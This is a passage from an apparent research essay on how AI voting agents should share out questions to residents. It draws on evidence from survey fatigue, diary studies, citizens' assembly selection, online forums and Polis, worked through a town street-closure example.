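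The tactic takes effort even under pooling. A resident who moved from group A's load to group B's would get 35 extra questions a year, which would take almost six hours at ten minutes each. Her random answers would also sometimes help pass proposals she opposed. Few people would do this alone, but a campaign group might organise its members to do it before an important decision. The work by Echenique and Prasad and by Conitzer and Sandholm is mathematical, so it shows that such incentives exist but not how often people would act on them.

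A council that tried to catch these residents would struggle to tell them apart from people who are undecided, private or unusual. It wouldn't need to catch them if each resident's voting agent cast only one vote. A resident who wanted to decide more for herself could tell her agent to ask her more often, and her neighbours would have little reason to object, because she would still have only one vote.

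## Whether people who are asked more often stop answering

All the counts for the street closure so far are based on the assumption that each resident the system asks will think about the question and reply. Group B gets eight times as many questions as group A, so if frequent asking wears people out, group B will lose more of its answers. A tired resident can skip a question, stop answering for good, or tap an answer without reading the question. The council could detect the first two in its logs, but a careless answer looks the same there as a considered one.

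### Experiments on frequency and length

Most of the experiments come from diary studies, in which an app prompts people several times a day to fill in a questionnaire about their mood or activities. In *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues randomly assigned 163 students in Belgium to three, six or nine questionnaires a day for two weeks, each with 30 or 60 items. They expected both frequency and length to do harm, but frequency made no significant difference to how many questionnaires students completed or how burdensome they found them. The researchers did find clear evidence that length affected both. They estimate that a woman with three prompts a day would complete 89% of the short questionnaires and 84% of the long ones. Students also rated the long ones 0.62 points more burdensome on a seven-point scale.

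Only two students left the study early. Both were in the group with nine long questionnaires a day, and both said the study took too much time. This is consistent with a heavy load making some people quit, but two people are far too few to establish it.

Students with more prompts also earned more, from 40 euros for three a day to 80 euros for nine, and the extra money may have kept them answering. Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021) avoided this problem in *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*. They gave 313 students either three or nine prompts a day for a week and then swapped the groups, so everyone did the same amount of work for the same pay. In the first week, the students with nine prompts felt much more burdened, by 0.83 standard deviations, but they answered 68% of prompts while the other group answered 71%, a difference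 that could be due to chance. A steady response rate therefore wouldn't prove to a council that people found the load light.

Businelle, Hébert and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment*, studied a broader sample of 411 American adults, with an average age of 48, over four weeks. Neither the frequency of prompts nor the length of the questionnaires significantly changed how many questionnaires people completed. People prompted four times a day were more likely to say there were too many prompts than people prompted twice a day, but they could also earn twice as much.

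| Experiment | Prompts a day | Effect of more prompts on share answered | Effect of more items on share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele and colleagues | 3, 6 or 9 | No significant difference | Fell from about 89% to 84% |
| Hasselhorn and colleagues | 3 or 9 | 71% and 68%, not significant | No significant difference, in a separate test |
| Businelle and colleagues | 2 or 4 | 82.4% and 84.5%, not significant | 84.5% and 82.4%, not significant |

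Two older experiments found a much larger effect. Porter, Whitcomb and Weitzer (2004), in *Multiple Surveys of Students and Survey Fatigue*, randomly varied how many surveys students at an American college received. In the first experiment, 67% of final-year students answered a survey if it was the only one they got, compared with 57% if another had come just before it. In the second, 68% of first-year students answered a survey about the dining halls if they had received no others that autumn, 58% if they had received one and 46% if they had received two.

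The content of the earlier surveys seems to have mattered as well as their number. When all the first-year students received a survey in March, 60% of those who had received no earlier survey answered it, as did 63% of those who had received only a short one about dining. Only 47% answered among those who had also received a long and intrusive survey about alcohol and drugs. A third earlier survey, about orientation week, made no further difference. Porter and colleagues think a core of students may answer whatever they are sent.

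Whether people had volunteered may explain why two extra surveys lowered response rates more than dozens of extra diary prompts did. Diary participants sign up for a fixed number of weeks, usually for money, and the people most likely to tire of the prompts may never join. According to a 2026 review, *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology*, the only meta-analysis to report enrolment found that 53% of the people recruited agreed to take part. The college students hadn't volunteered for a series of surveys. If the council gave every resident an agent, the residents would be much like those students, while DAO members who chose their own agents would be more like the diary volunteers.

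The questions also differ. Businelle and colleagues' questionnaires took one to three minutes and asked people about themselves. If a resident needs ten minutes to read about a planning decision, her task is more like answering a long questionnaire than answering short ones often, so the harm from length may predict her reaction better than the effect of frequency. Forty such questions a year is a light load compared with a diary study, but it has no end date.

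### What happens over months and years

Across diary studies, the number of prompts a day usually makes little difference to the share that people answer. *Study Features and Response Compliance in Ecological Momentary Assessment Research* (Davanzo, d'Huart and colleagues, 2023) summarises a meta-analysis in which Wrzus and Neubauer covered 477 articles and found no link between the two. They did find that people answered more when researchers paid them. Two reviews published in 2026 reached similar conclusions about frequency. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* pooled 23 studies, in which patients answered 79% of prompts on average, and *A Systematic Review of Ecological Momentary Assessment Procedures of Self-Harm* covered studies of adolescents and young adults.

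Businelle and colleagues note that other meta-analyses did find fewer answers with more daily prompts. All such comparisons between studies are weaker evidence than the experiments, because researchers who plan frequent prompts tend to write shorter questionnaires, which can hide the effects of both prompt frequency and questionnaire length.

The results for total load are more consistent. Across 488 studies, *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2021) found that people answered a smaller share of questionnaires when a study had more of them or lasted more days. In *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study* (2023), Howard and Lamb sent 182 surveys to 196 students who drank alcohol. The students answered 89% at the start and 70% by the fourteenth week. Unannounced bonuses didn't help, and students who won a gift card answered fewer surveys the week after.

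Long-running panels, which interview the same households every few months or years, also lose people. In research that Porter and colleagues review, refusals in several American government panels rose with each interview, although the increase tapered off after the first few. In one experiment, telling people about later interviews cut participation in the first by 5 percentage points. But the US Department of Agriculture found no link between how often it had contacted farmers before and whether they answered a later survey.

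Elections may be a closer comparison than diary studies, because voters are unpaid and elections recur indefinitely. *Election frequency and voter turnout* (Kostelka, Krejcova and colleagues, 2023) argues that elections of all types have a combined effect on turnout, so a local vote could reduce participation in a national one. The paper tests this theory using elections and referendums in 22 European democracies between 1939 and 2019, two natural experiments and survey data. *Understanding Voter Fatigue* (Kostelka, 2025) concludes from the research as a whole that frequent elections depress turnout.

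Kostelka also ran an experiment, with 12,221 people in five countries, to find out why this happens. People's tolerance of someone not voting rose in proportion to the number of past elections in the situation they considered. This measures approval of abstention rather than abstention itself. If the same happens with voting agents, residents might come to see ignoring a question as normal, and a council that reminded them of their civic duty might get little response.

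### Answers given without care

People who stay in a study can lower the burden by paying less attention. Eisele and colleagues found that students with the long questionnaire reported paying slightly less attention, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers also hid an item in the questionnaire that told students which answer to choose. Students got it wrong 3.6% of the time, too rarely for a useful comparison between the groups.

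Ulitzsch, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2025) later analysed the same students' data in *Investigating the effect of experience sampling study design* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about whether frequent prompts or long questionnaires do more harm. They used the time students spent on each screen to estimate how often they answered carelessly. More frequent prompts led to more careless answers and to a steeper rise in carelessness from day to day, while longer questionnaires did not. The researchers suggest that people deal with the two burdens differently. Together with the earlier results, this would mean that students skipped more of the long questionnaires and rushed more of the frequent ones.

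Speed is an imperfect sign of carelessness, because people also get faster with practice. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, report that response times among 706 American adults fell by 32% over a week, with most of the drop in the first nine prompts. Ulitzsch and colleagues used a statistical model to separate quick but attentive answers from careless ones, but its estimates were not substantially related to the hidden item or to students' own reports of their attention. The model may detect carelessness that those measures miss, or it may mislabel some practised students as careless. Until someone settles this, the finding that asking people more often doesn't lower response rates is only partly reassuring.

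A careless answer can be worse for an individual vote than no answer. If the agent's guesses on these decisions are right 60% of the time, as before, and a member of group B ignores 20 of her 40 questions, the agent will cast about 8 of those 20 votes against her wishes. If she taps yes or no at random instead, about 10 will go against her wishes, and the model will then learn from answers that don't reflect what she wants.

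### How repeated questions change the answers

Even a careful person may answer differently because of earlier questions, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. Stone and colleagues review several forms of it and say only that these can occur in repeated surveys.

Being asked questions sometimes changes what people think or do. Health programmes ask people to record their exercise partly because recording it can encourage them to do more. Similarly, a resident who gets ten questions a year about traffic may start to notice how fast cars drive down her street, and come to support a closure she would once have ignored. Her new opinion is genuine, but neighbours who weren't asked haven't gone through the same change.

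In other cases, people's answers change but what they feel or think does not. People tend to report more negative feelings at the start of a study than later on, even when there is no apparent reason for an improvement. They can also start to interpret a question differently. In one study that Stone and colleagues describe, people who answered a series of items about anxiety gradually worked out what the questionnaire was about and set a higher standard for calling themselves anxious. A resident might similarly say she "supports" anything harmless in January but save the word for projects she cares about by December, which a model would wrongly record as a change of mind.

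Researchers can tell a real change from a change in reporting only by comparing the answers with an objective measure, and a council has no such measure of what people want. The council could ask a new random sample of group B the same question and see whether they answer differently from members who have been answering for years. A difference would suggest conditioning, unless the people willing to keep answering were already different from the rest of the group.

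Conditioning weakens the case for inverse-probability weighting. On the street closure, each answer from group B stands for 2.5 residents, most of whom weren't asked this question. If years of questions have changed the views of the residents asked most often, their answers no longer represent the others, even if the council calculates the weights correctly.

### Whether some groups tire sooner

If everyone tolerated questions equally well, group B would still lose more answers than group A because it gets more questions. Giving everyone the same number would then remove the difference. But if poorer, less educated or disabled residents tire sooner, a difference would remain, because more of them would stop answering after the same number of questions.

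Diary studies mostly find that people who are asked more often don't stop answering. Hasselhorn and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which patients with chronic pain answered as large a share of prompts at 12 a day as at 3, though they felt more burdened. In Businelle and colleagues' sample, completion didn't differ by income, education, race or chronic illness after adjustment for other characteristics. People with signs of current depression completed 82.2% of questionnaires and those who had had problems with alcohol or drugs completed 78.4%, compared with 84.3% for others in both cases. Howard and Lamb found no demographic or mental health differences between students who answered more and students who answered less.

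These results come from people who had agreed to take part and could use the app. Businelle and colleagues required a smartphone and English above a sixth-grade level, and Eisele and colleagues admitted only Dutch speakers. The studies therefore can't show how long a resident would keep answering if she struggled to read the language or had a disability that made the app hard to use. Each question would take her longer to answer, and longer questionnaires reduced response rates in Eisele and colleagues' experiment.

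Porter and colleagues found a possible difference by race, again among students who hadn't volunteered. After three earlier surveys, the response rate to the March survey was 27 percentage points lower among nonwhite students and 5 points lower among white students. But the groups were small, and the gap was significant only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%. In the other experiment, an earlier survey reduced the response rate more among white students, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

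Kostelka's experiment suggests that frequent elections affect different groups equally. According to the abstract of *Understanding Voter Fatigue*, they made abstention more acceptable in all major social groups, including politically engaged people and those who see voting as a duty. On this evidence, differences in how often people are asked are a better-supported reason to expect unequal dropout than differences in their patience. A council should still check its own logs for residents who read slowly or use assistive technology, since the research has mostly left them out.

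### The town when half of group B's answers are missing

Suppose members of group B answer only half of their questions and members of group A answer all of theirs. On the street closure, the council gets 20 answers from group B instead of 40. If those who reply are typical of the group, 16 of the 20 are in favour. Support in the whole town is still 44%.

| Counting rule | Reported support when everyone replies | Reported support when half of group B replies |
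|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 58.8% | 52.3% |
| Imputation | 41.6% | 40.8% |
| Weighting that ignores the missing replies | 44.0% | 42.1% |
| Weighting that corrects for them | 44.0% | 44.0% |

The pooled estimate moves closer to the truth, but only because group B's excess share of the answers has shrunk. The imputed estimate moves further away, because the model's mistaken prediction of 40% support now replaces the missing answers of 20 more members of group B. The same happens with voting agents that guess when their owners don't reply.

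Weighting fails if the council divides each answer only by the chance that the system asked for it. Group B's 20 answers, at 2.5 each, then count as 50 residents instead of 100. The council can fix this by dividing by the chance that a resident was asked and replied, which is 40% × 50% = 20%. Each answer from group B then counts as 5 residents, and the 16 supporters count as 80.

Correcting the weights works only if the people who stop answering hold the same views as those who continue. Suppose supporters of the closure lose patience faster, perhaps because they have backed similar proposals for years without seeing any result. If only 12 of the 20 replies are in favour, they count as 60 supporters under the corrected weights, and reported support is 42%, which is too low even though the council has corrected for the number of answers.

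It can at least calculate how wrong the total might be. If 16 of the 20 people who replied support the closure, the other 20 could all oppose it or all support it. Support would then be between 40% and 90% among the 40 people asked, and between 40% and 45% in the estimate for the whole town. The closure fails either way, ignoring sampling error. In a closer contest, the missing replies could change the outcome.

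Careless answers would be harder to handle than missing ones. If all 40 members of group B reply but half of them answer at random, the council can expect 16 supporters among the careful replies and 10 among the careless ones. The correctly weighted estimate would then be 42.5%, about as far off as when the council ignored the missing replies. But the logs would show a 100% response rate, so the council would have no sign that a correction is needed.

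### Silence and the next question

When a resident stops answering, the system has no new answers to improve its predictions about her. It can ask again, which adds to the burden of being consulted, or guess, which risks acting on a wrong prediction of what she wants.

If the system keeps asking a person who has stopped answering, she will get more questions than if she had answered. In the earlier projection, half of group B's 40 questions arose because the model had little data, and the number of these questions halved each year as answers arrived. If the model learns in proportion to the share of questions she answers, that number will fall more slowly when she answers fewer of them.

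| Share of questions answered | Questions in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 30 | 25 | 95 |
| Half | 40 | 35 | 31 | 106 |
| None | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |

The resident who was too busy to answer now gets the most interruptions, and she may turn off notifications. If she instead answers carelessly, tapping at random, the model will keep treating her as undecided and keep asking. If she taps "approve" every time, it will soon predict with high confidence that she approves of everything, stop asking, and vote to approve.

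A designer could instead have the system take into account how likely she is to reply. Let r be that chance and d the cost of the interruption itself, which she bears even if she ignores the question. As before, 1 − p is the model's doubt, L the loss from a wrong vote and c the cost of answering. Asking is then worthwhile when

r[(1 − p)L − c] > d, or equivalently 1 − p > c/L + d/(rL).

Suppose, as before, that a wrong vote loses 100 minutes and an answer takes 10, and that each interruption takes 1 more. The system will then ask a resident who answers nine questions in ten when its doubt about her vote exceeds about 11%. For a resident who answers one in twenty, the threshold is 30%. The higher threshold spares her some pointless interruptions, but the system guesses more of her votes and gets no answers to show when those guesses are wrong.

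The builder may not have enough data to estimate r for each person and may instead use the average for similar people. A member of group B who answers every question would then get fewer questions because others like her have stopped replying.

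## Who takes part in citizens' assemblies and online civic platforms

Organisers of citizens' assemblies also have to estimate who will reply. In an assembly, members of the public chosen by lot spend several days learning about an issue and then recommend what to do. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) lists recent assemblies held by the European Commission on food waste, the Netherlands on climate policy and Ireland on drug use. Assemblies resemble the town's case more than diary studies do, because a public body sends the invitations and the questions concern public decisions. Online civic platforms, where people can usually contribute as much as they like, are less similar, but they show what happens when a few people contribute far more than everyone else.

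### Who accepts an invitation

Typically, only 2% to 5% of people invited to a citizens' assembly are willing to take part, according to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020). The paper's main example is Climate Assembly UK, which met over several weekends in 2020 to consider how the country could reach net zero emissions. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that selects assembly members, wrote to 30,000 randomly chosen households, which included about 60,000 eligible people. About 1,700 of those people, or 2.9%, volunteered for the 110 places.

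People who ignore the invitation letter leave no record, so organisers can't compare them with the volunteers directly. Flanigan and colleagues instead compared the volunteers with 1,915 people from a general population survey and estimated each volunteer's chance of accepting. A high level of education raised that chance most. Older people, city dwellers, men and non-white people were also more likely to accept. The volunteer least likely to accept had an estimated chance of 0.78%, about a quarter of the average.

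Views on the topic may matter even more. Only four volunteers said they were not at all concerned about climate change, although a panel matching the population would have given such people 6.5 of its 110 seats. If the 60,000 people invited also matched the population, about 3,500 of them were unconcerned, and roughly one in 900 of those volunteered. Flanigan and colleagues say the organisers should have sent many more invitations to get enough volunteers from groups like this.

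*Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026), which describes a panel near Manchester, notes that assemblies have seldom selected members by political views and have become politically unbalanced as a result. A council that consulted only willing residents could have the same problem, because those who care least about traffic would be least likely to answer questions about it.

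### How organisers make up for refusals

A panel drawn at random from the volunteers would contain too many graduates. Organisers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. To fill them, they have to give a better chance of a seat to volunteers from groups in which most people refuse to take part.

Suppose the town invites all 1,000 residents to apply for a panel of 20, and 10% of group A and 5% of group B accept.

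| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents invited | 900 | 100 |
| Volunteers | 90 | 5 |
| Seats under the quota | 18 | 2 |
| A volunteer's chance of a seat | 20% | 40% |
| A resident's chance of a seat before anyone replies | 2% | 2% |

Volunteers from group B are twice as likely to get a seat, which exactly offsets their group's lower acceptance rate. Flanigan and colleagues turn this into a general rule. If qᵢ is volunteer i's estimated chance of accepting and the panel has k seats, her chance of selection is

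πᵢ = k × (1/qᵢ) / Σ(1/qⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the volunteers. This is inverse-probability weighting, but it decides who gets a seat instead of how much an answer counts. It also has the same weakness, because the five volunteers from group B may not be typical of the 95 who refused.

Quotas on single traits can miss people with unusual combinations of them. A panel with enough women and enough young people may still have hardly any young women. Flanigan and colleagues simulated the method that the Sortition Foundation was using, which filled the quotas one person at a time. Some people's overall chance of a seat was less than half of an equal share, while others' was 1.3 times that share. The method did too little to raise the chances of people who belonged to several groups that were reluctant to take part.

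Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, introduced Leximin, an algorithm that raises the lowest individual chance of selection as far as the quotas allow, then the next lowest, and so on. They compared it with the Sortition Foundation's earlier method on data from ten assemblies, including these four.

| Organiser of the assembly | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, earlier method | Lowest chance, Leximin |
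|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | At most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | At most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | At most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | At most 14.9% | 20.0% |

In the median assembly, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance of being selected under the earlier method than any volunteer had under the selection algorithm Leximin. The Sortition Foundation had used Leximin for more than 40 panels by June 2021.

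Researchers still disagree about what the lottery should achieve. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) points to drawbacks in the technique behind Leximin and proposes making the draw as random as the quotas allow. It also considers how many seats a group with no quota should get on average. The town's hard-to-predict residents would have no quota, since no census category identifies them.

These methods give some support to the view that hard-to-predict people are owed more questions, because organisers accept unequal chances among volunteers to give all citizens nearly equal chances. But they are correcting an inequality that refusals have already created. When the town gives group B eight times group A's selection probability, nobody has refused yet, so if the aim is to estimate the town's opinion, the town is creating a new inequality. Flanigan and colleagues quote the political theorist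 Engelstad, who called equal chances the "strongest normative argument" for choosing people by lot. His argument supports the objection about extra influence, unless the questions are meant to get each resident's own vote right.

Volunteers for an assembly have asked for a seat, so a better chance of getting one benefits them. A member of group B, however, may not want any of her 40 questions.

### Who drops out after selection

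Some people chosen for a panel withdraw before its first meeting, which can be months away, and others don't turn up on the day. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, studied records from 3 assemblies in the United States and 22 in Canada. Members were more likely to drop out if they were young, Indigenous, from a racial minority, among the least educated or in less secure housing. The pattern was largely the same in both countries.

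The evidence on income itself is weaker. For some of the Canadian assemblies, the researchers had to infer people's incomes from how often they flew, so housing may be a better sign of who was short of money.

Assos and colleagues think the differences arise because people with little money find it harder to overcome illness, a cancelled childminder, a last-minute shift or a transport problem. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. It would also help explain why the diary studies found few differences between groups, since people can answer a questionnaire on a phone without arranging childcare or travel.

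These gaps remain even though assemblies usually pay their members and cover travel to meetings. The gaps might be wider without the money. Assos and colleagues didn't compare assemblies that offered different pay, childcare or translation, so their records can't show how much any of these helps.

The dropout figures support the view that asking people often can burden them unfairly, because the same commitment is harder for some people to keep. They don't show that more requests make people leave, since each member agreed to a single assembly.

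Organisers prepare for dropouts by keeping alternates, who are spare members ready to take a seat. Some select an entire duplicate panel and pay everyone on it to attend the first day. Assos and colleagues instead choose alternates using each member's estimated chance of leaving. These estimates roughly matched the number of dropouts in each group in one of the three American assemblies, but they were far off in the other two, although one of those lost only one member. In those two assemblies, the method did better when it assumed that everyone was equally likely to leave. A builder who used group averages to decide which residents to stop asking could make a similar mistake.

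Even a small error in the estimated dropout rates can matter if the organiser insists on meeting every quota exactly. Suppose members of one group never leave and members of another leave 1% of the time. An organiser who mixed up the two rates would keep all the alternates for the group that doesn't need them. If the organiser instead tries to minimise the distance from the quotas, Assos and colleagues prove that the extra shortfall grows at most in proportion to the error.

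The panel near Manchester met over a longer period, so it is a closer comparison for a voting agent that keeps asking residents questions. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* reports that the panel lost members as their circumstances changed. Partway through, the organisers used market research methods, rather than a new lottery, to recruit seven replacements with the same traits as those who had left. This restored the mix of people on the panel. The new members spent a day catching up, with help from five existing members. The town could also recruit replacements if it wanted only an estimate of group B's opinion, but a replacement cannot tell an agent how a particular resident wants to vote.

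### Who writes most of an online forum

On many open platforms, a small minority writes a large share of the content. *Discursive Equality and Everyday Talk Online* (Graham and Wright, 2014) measured this on the forum of MoneySavingExpert, a British consumer finance website. The study classed anyone with more than 2,000 posts as a "super-poster", one of its three types of super-participant. The 2,052 super-posters made up 0.4% of the listed users and wrote 47% of more than 25 million posts. Nearly 200,000 users had posted only once. The town's group B also supplies 47% of the answers, but it makes up 10% of the population rather than 0.4%.

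A small share of participants also writes much of the content on civic and political forums. Graham and Wright cite a study of an online debate in Hamburg in which 20% of the participants wrote 75% of the posts. Ten people wrote more than a quarter of the over 500,000 messages on an Italian political party's forum.

People who post a lot don't necessarily push others out. Graham and Wright read 1,699 posts by 25 of the super-posters and found that 81% were replies to other people. The super-posters often told personal stories, gave advice or offered encouragement, and most didn't insult others or try to stop them from posting. In political discussions they gave reasons for 86% of their claims. Only two of the 25 had started more than 200 discussions, so most of them wrote a large share of the posts without setting the agenda.

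Graham and Wright recognise that a dominant minority may lead some readers of the forum not to join in, but the posts can't show who those readers were. In *The impact of 'super-participants' on everyday political talk*, Wright (2018) later found that super-participants affected the nature of political discussion on a forum. His definition included people who set the agenda or moderated debates as well as those who wrote a lot.

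Theorists of online debate disagree about whether it is unfair in itself for some people to post more than others. Some ask only that everyone can take part and is treated with respect. Others want people to contribute roughly equally, which a forum in Minnesota tried to achieve by limiting each person to two posts a day.

The forum evidence mainly supports the objection about extra influence. If a council counted posts for and against the street closure, a few hundred enthusiasts could outweigh thousands of other residents. The risk is smaller if the council reads the posts for their arguments and holds a separate vote, because repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger. Even then, the council would hear mostly about problems that frequent posters had noticed.

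### Polis and the comments most people never see

Polis is an open-source tool that governments use for consultations. Participants write short comments and vote to agree or disagree with other people's comments. In Taiwan, a government-backed process called vTaiwan used Polis to discuss the regulation of ride-sharing services.

*Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in the ride-sharing discussion voted on an average of 10.57 of its 197 comments, or about 5%. Few people have time to judge all 197, and early visitors can't vote on comments that haven't been written yet. The software chooses which comments to show each person partly at random, favoring those with few votes so far and those that divide participants into camps.

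With so many votes missing, it is hard to tell which opinions the same people tend to hold. If 1,000 people each voted on a random 5% of the comments, about 50 would vote on any given comment, but only two or three would vote on both comments in any given pair.

A list of the most popular comments can leave out a very large minority. Suppose 51 of 100 participants agree with one set of five comments and the other 49 agree with a different set of five. A list of the five most popular comments would then contain nothing that the 49 support. To prevent this, Polis groups people who vote alike and shows comments that set each group apart. Halpern and colleagues think this has worked well in practice but point out that it doesn't guarantee fair representation.

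They propose a minimum standard called justified representation. If n people take part and the list has k comments, then in any group of at least n/k people who all agree with the same comment, at least one person must agree with something on the list. In the town, the standard would not require a list of five comments to include anything group B agrees with, because its 100 members are fewer than 1,000/5 = 200. If they all agreed with the same comment, a list of ten would have to include something that at least one of them agrees with.

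Proportional approval voting is one way to meet the standard. Each person gives a list one point for the first comment on it that she agrees with, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. The list with the most points wins.

| Comments on the list from the majority's set and the minority's set | Points from the 51 | Points from the 49 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 116.5 | 0 | 116.5 |
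| 4 and 1 | 106.3 | 49.0 | 155.3 |
| 3 and 2 | 93.5 | 73.5 | 167.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 76.5 | 89.8 | 166.3 |

The winning list has three comments from the majority's set and two from the minority's, which is close to the groups' shares of the participants.

To score a list, the organiser has to know how support for different comments overlaps, and Polis lacks this information. Halpern and colleagues prove that fixing in advance which comments people will see is impractical, because in the worst case the number of people needed grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments. Doubling the comments would then require about 2,000 times as many people. They propose using earlier votes to choose which comments to show later participants, so that the number of people needed grows only slightly faster than the number of comments. In tests on data from Polis and Reddit, this method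 produced lists that met the standard or came close, even though each person voted on few comments.

The method adapts the questions without asking some people more often than others, because it assumes that each set of comments goes to a participant chosen at random. It therefore supports the idea that a sizeable minority is owed a place in the result, but doesn't support sending that minority extra questions. It also gives early participants a small advantage, since their votes affect what everyone else sees.

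In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to invite roughly 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they turned the public's statements into a "constitution", or written set of principles, and trained a model to follow it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the resulting model's performance as equivalent or even superior, but objects that the process involved a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. A participant with unusual values could have voted on every statement and still found none of her values in the constitution.

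### People who choose themselves and people the system chooses

Members of group B get many questions because a model predicts them badly, and unlike super-posters, who choose to write a lot, they may have no interest in answering. The forum figures show that people who contribute more can gain more influence when nothing corrects for volume, but the council can't infer from them whether the people it asks often will answer often.

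The people who volunteer most may be the ones a model predicts best. High education was the strongest predictor of volunteering for Climate Assembly UK, and Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education. Assos and colleagues found that people with the least education were more likely to drop out. These studies took place in different countries and measured different things, but together they suggest that many hard-to-predict people rarely volunteer. If the council replaced its voting agents with an open forum, it might hear less from group B than it does now.

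Frequent posters aren't always privileged. Many of the super-posters on MoneySavingExpert said they were accountants, financial advisers or lawyers, but others wrote about living on benefits. A forum about saving money may attract more people who are short of it than a city's planning consultation would.

Assemblies are a better guide to whether people will answer, because the organiser approaches people first. Their acceptance rates suggest that reluctance alone is unlikely to cancel out the town's unequal questioning. The system sends 4,500 questions a year to group A and 4,000 to group B. Group B would supply only a tenth of the answers, in line with its share of the population, if its response rate were an eighth of group A's. The least likely volunteer for Climate Assembly UK was about a quarter as likely to accept as the average person invited. If group B were that much more reluctant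 than group A, it would still supply about 19% of the answers. The real gap in response rates could well be smaller, because answering a ten-minute question is much easier than giving up several weekends.

Someone who ignores an invitation to a citizens' assembly loses her chance of a seat, but she can still vote in elections and nobody records an opinion for her. If she ignores her agent's questions, it may vote against her wishes. She therefore has a stronger reason to answer her agent than to answer any assembly invitation, so low acceptance rates for assemblies don't show that people would ignore their agents as readily.

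## Ways to share out the questions and what each costs

Even if group B's members answer as readily as everyone else, each gets eight times as many questions as a member of group A. The council could put some of those questions to other people, pay for the answers, or let the agents guess more often. Each remedy has a drawback, which sometimes falls on group B. The research on these remedies comes from surveys and data labelling, so most of the figures for voting agents have to come from the town.

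### Mixing targeted and equal selection

Li and colleagues propose a compromise between asking the people a model is unsure about and asking everyone equally often. They want more accurate estimates, not a fairer load, but their method also evens out the load. In its simplest form, a person's selection probability becomes

(1 − m)π + mπ̄,

where π is her probability under targeted selection, π̄ is the average probability and m is the share of equal selection. With a half-and-half mix, a member of group B gets ½ × 40 + ½ × 8.5 = 24.25 questions a year and a member of group A gets ½ × 5 + ½ × 8.5 = 6.75. The total is still 8,500.

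This makes the estimate of the town's opinion less precise if targeted selection was already the best design, as it would be if the model's typical error were eight times as large for group B as for group A. The table shows the effect on the part of the variance that depends on selection. It uses the earlier sum of squared errors divided by selection probabilities, with errors of 1 for group A and 8 for group B, and with questions per year in place of the probabilities.

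| Selection | Questions per member of A | Questions per member of B | Sum for A + sum for B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 5 | 40 | 900 × 1/5 + 100 × 64/40 = 340 | None |
| Half and half | 6.75 | 24.25 | 900 × 1/6.75 + 100 × 64/24.25 = 397 | +17% |
| Equal | 8.5 | 8.5 | 900 × 1/8.5 + 100 × 64/8.5 = 859 | +153% |

Closing half of the gap between the groups is therefore cheap, and closing the rest is expensive.

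For yes-or-no votes, the mix may not make the total any less accurate. An error eight times as large for group B would mean the model was wrong about that group 64 times as often, which is hardly realistic. With the error rates used earlier, 5% for group A and 45% for group B, the half-and-half mix reduces this part of the variance by 16%, and fully equal selection raises it by only 5%. The mix helps here because the town already asks group B more often than is best for an accurate total.

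Li and colleagues recommend a geometric mix by default, which blends the probabilities by multiplying instead of adding. At the halfway point, it reduces the ratio between the groups' loads from 8 to the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Group B's members would then get about 20 questions each and group A's about 7. Of the three kinds of mix the researchers compared on an election survey, the geometric one gave the most precise estimates.

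To choose m, they collect an initial batch of answers and estimate the model's errors from it. They then pick the mix that would do best if those estimates were wrong by up to a set amount. In the election survey, targeted selection did worse than equal selection when the initial batch was small, but better once the batch was large enough. The mix did at least as well as either, starting close to equal selection and moving towards targeted selection as the error estimates improved.

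The researchers found the same weakness with census data on age and income in California, where the precision of targeted selection depended heavily on how well they had estimated the errors. They found it again when they used GPT-4o's stated confidence to decide which texts people should label for political bias, politeness and misinformation. That confidence was often too high, and the resulting huge weights often made the estimates imprecise.

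Mixing reduces the burden on group B and its excess influence, but the council would still need to weight the answers. Group B would still supply 29% of them. If the council pooled the answers without weighting, it would report 51% support for the street closure, still a majority, when true support is 44%.

The mix is harder to defend if the questions settle individual votes. A member of group B would answer questions about roughly 22 of her 40 doubtful decisions and two or three on which her agent was already confident. Those two or three answers could reveal where the agent was confident but wrong. But the agent would guess her other 18 doubtful votes and, at 60% confidence, get about 7 wrong.

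### Asking more people about the hard questions

The council could instead give everyone the same load and ask more people about some decisions than others. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, work out how many people should answer each survey question when a language model has already predicted the answers. They start from what they call a question's rectification difficulty,

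A = Var(Y − λF),

where Y is a person's answer, F is the model's prediction of it and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the prediction that makes A smallest. A is the variation in people's answers that remains after the best use of the model. If n people answer, the variance of the estimated average is A/n. The best design makes n proportional to

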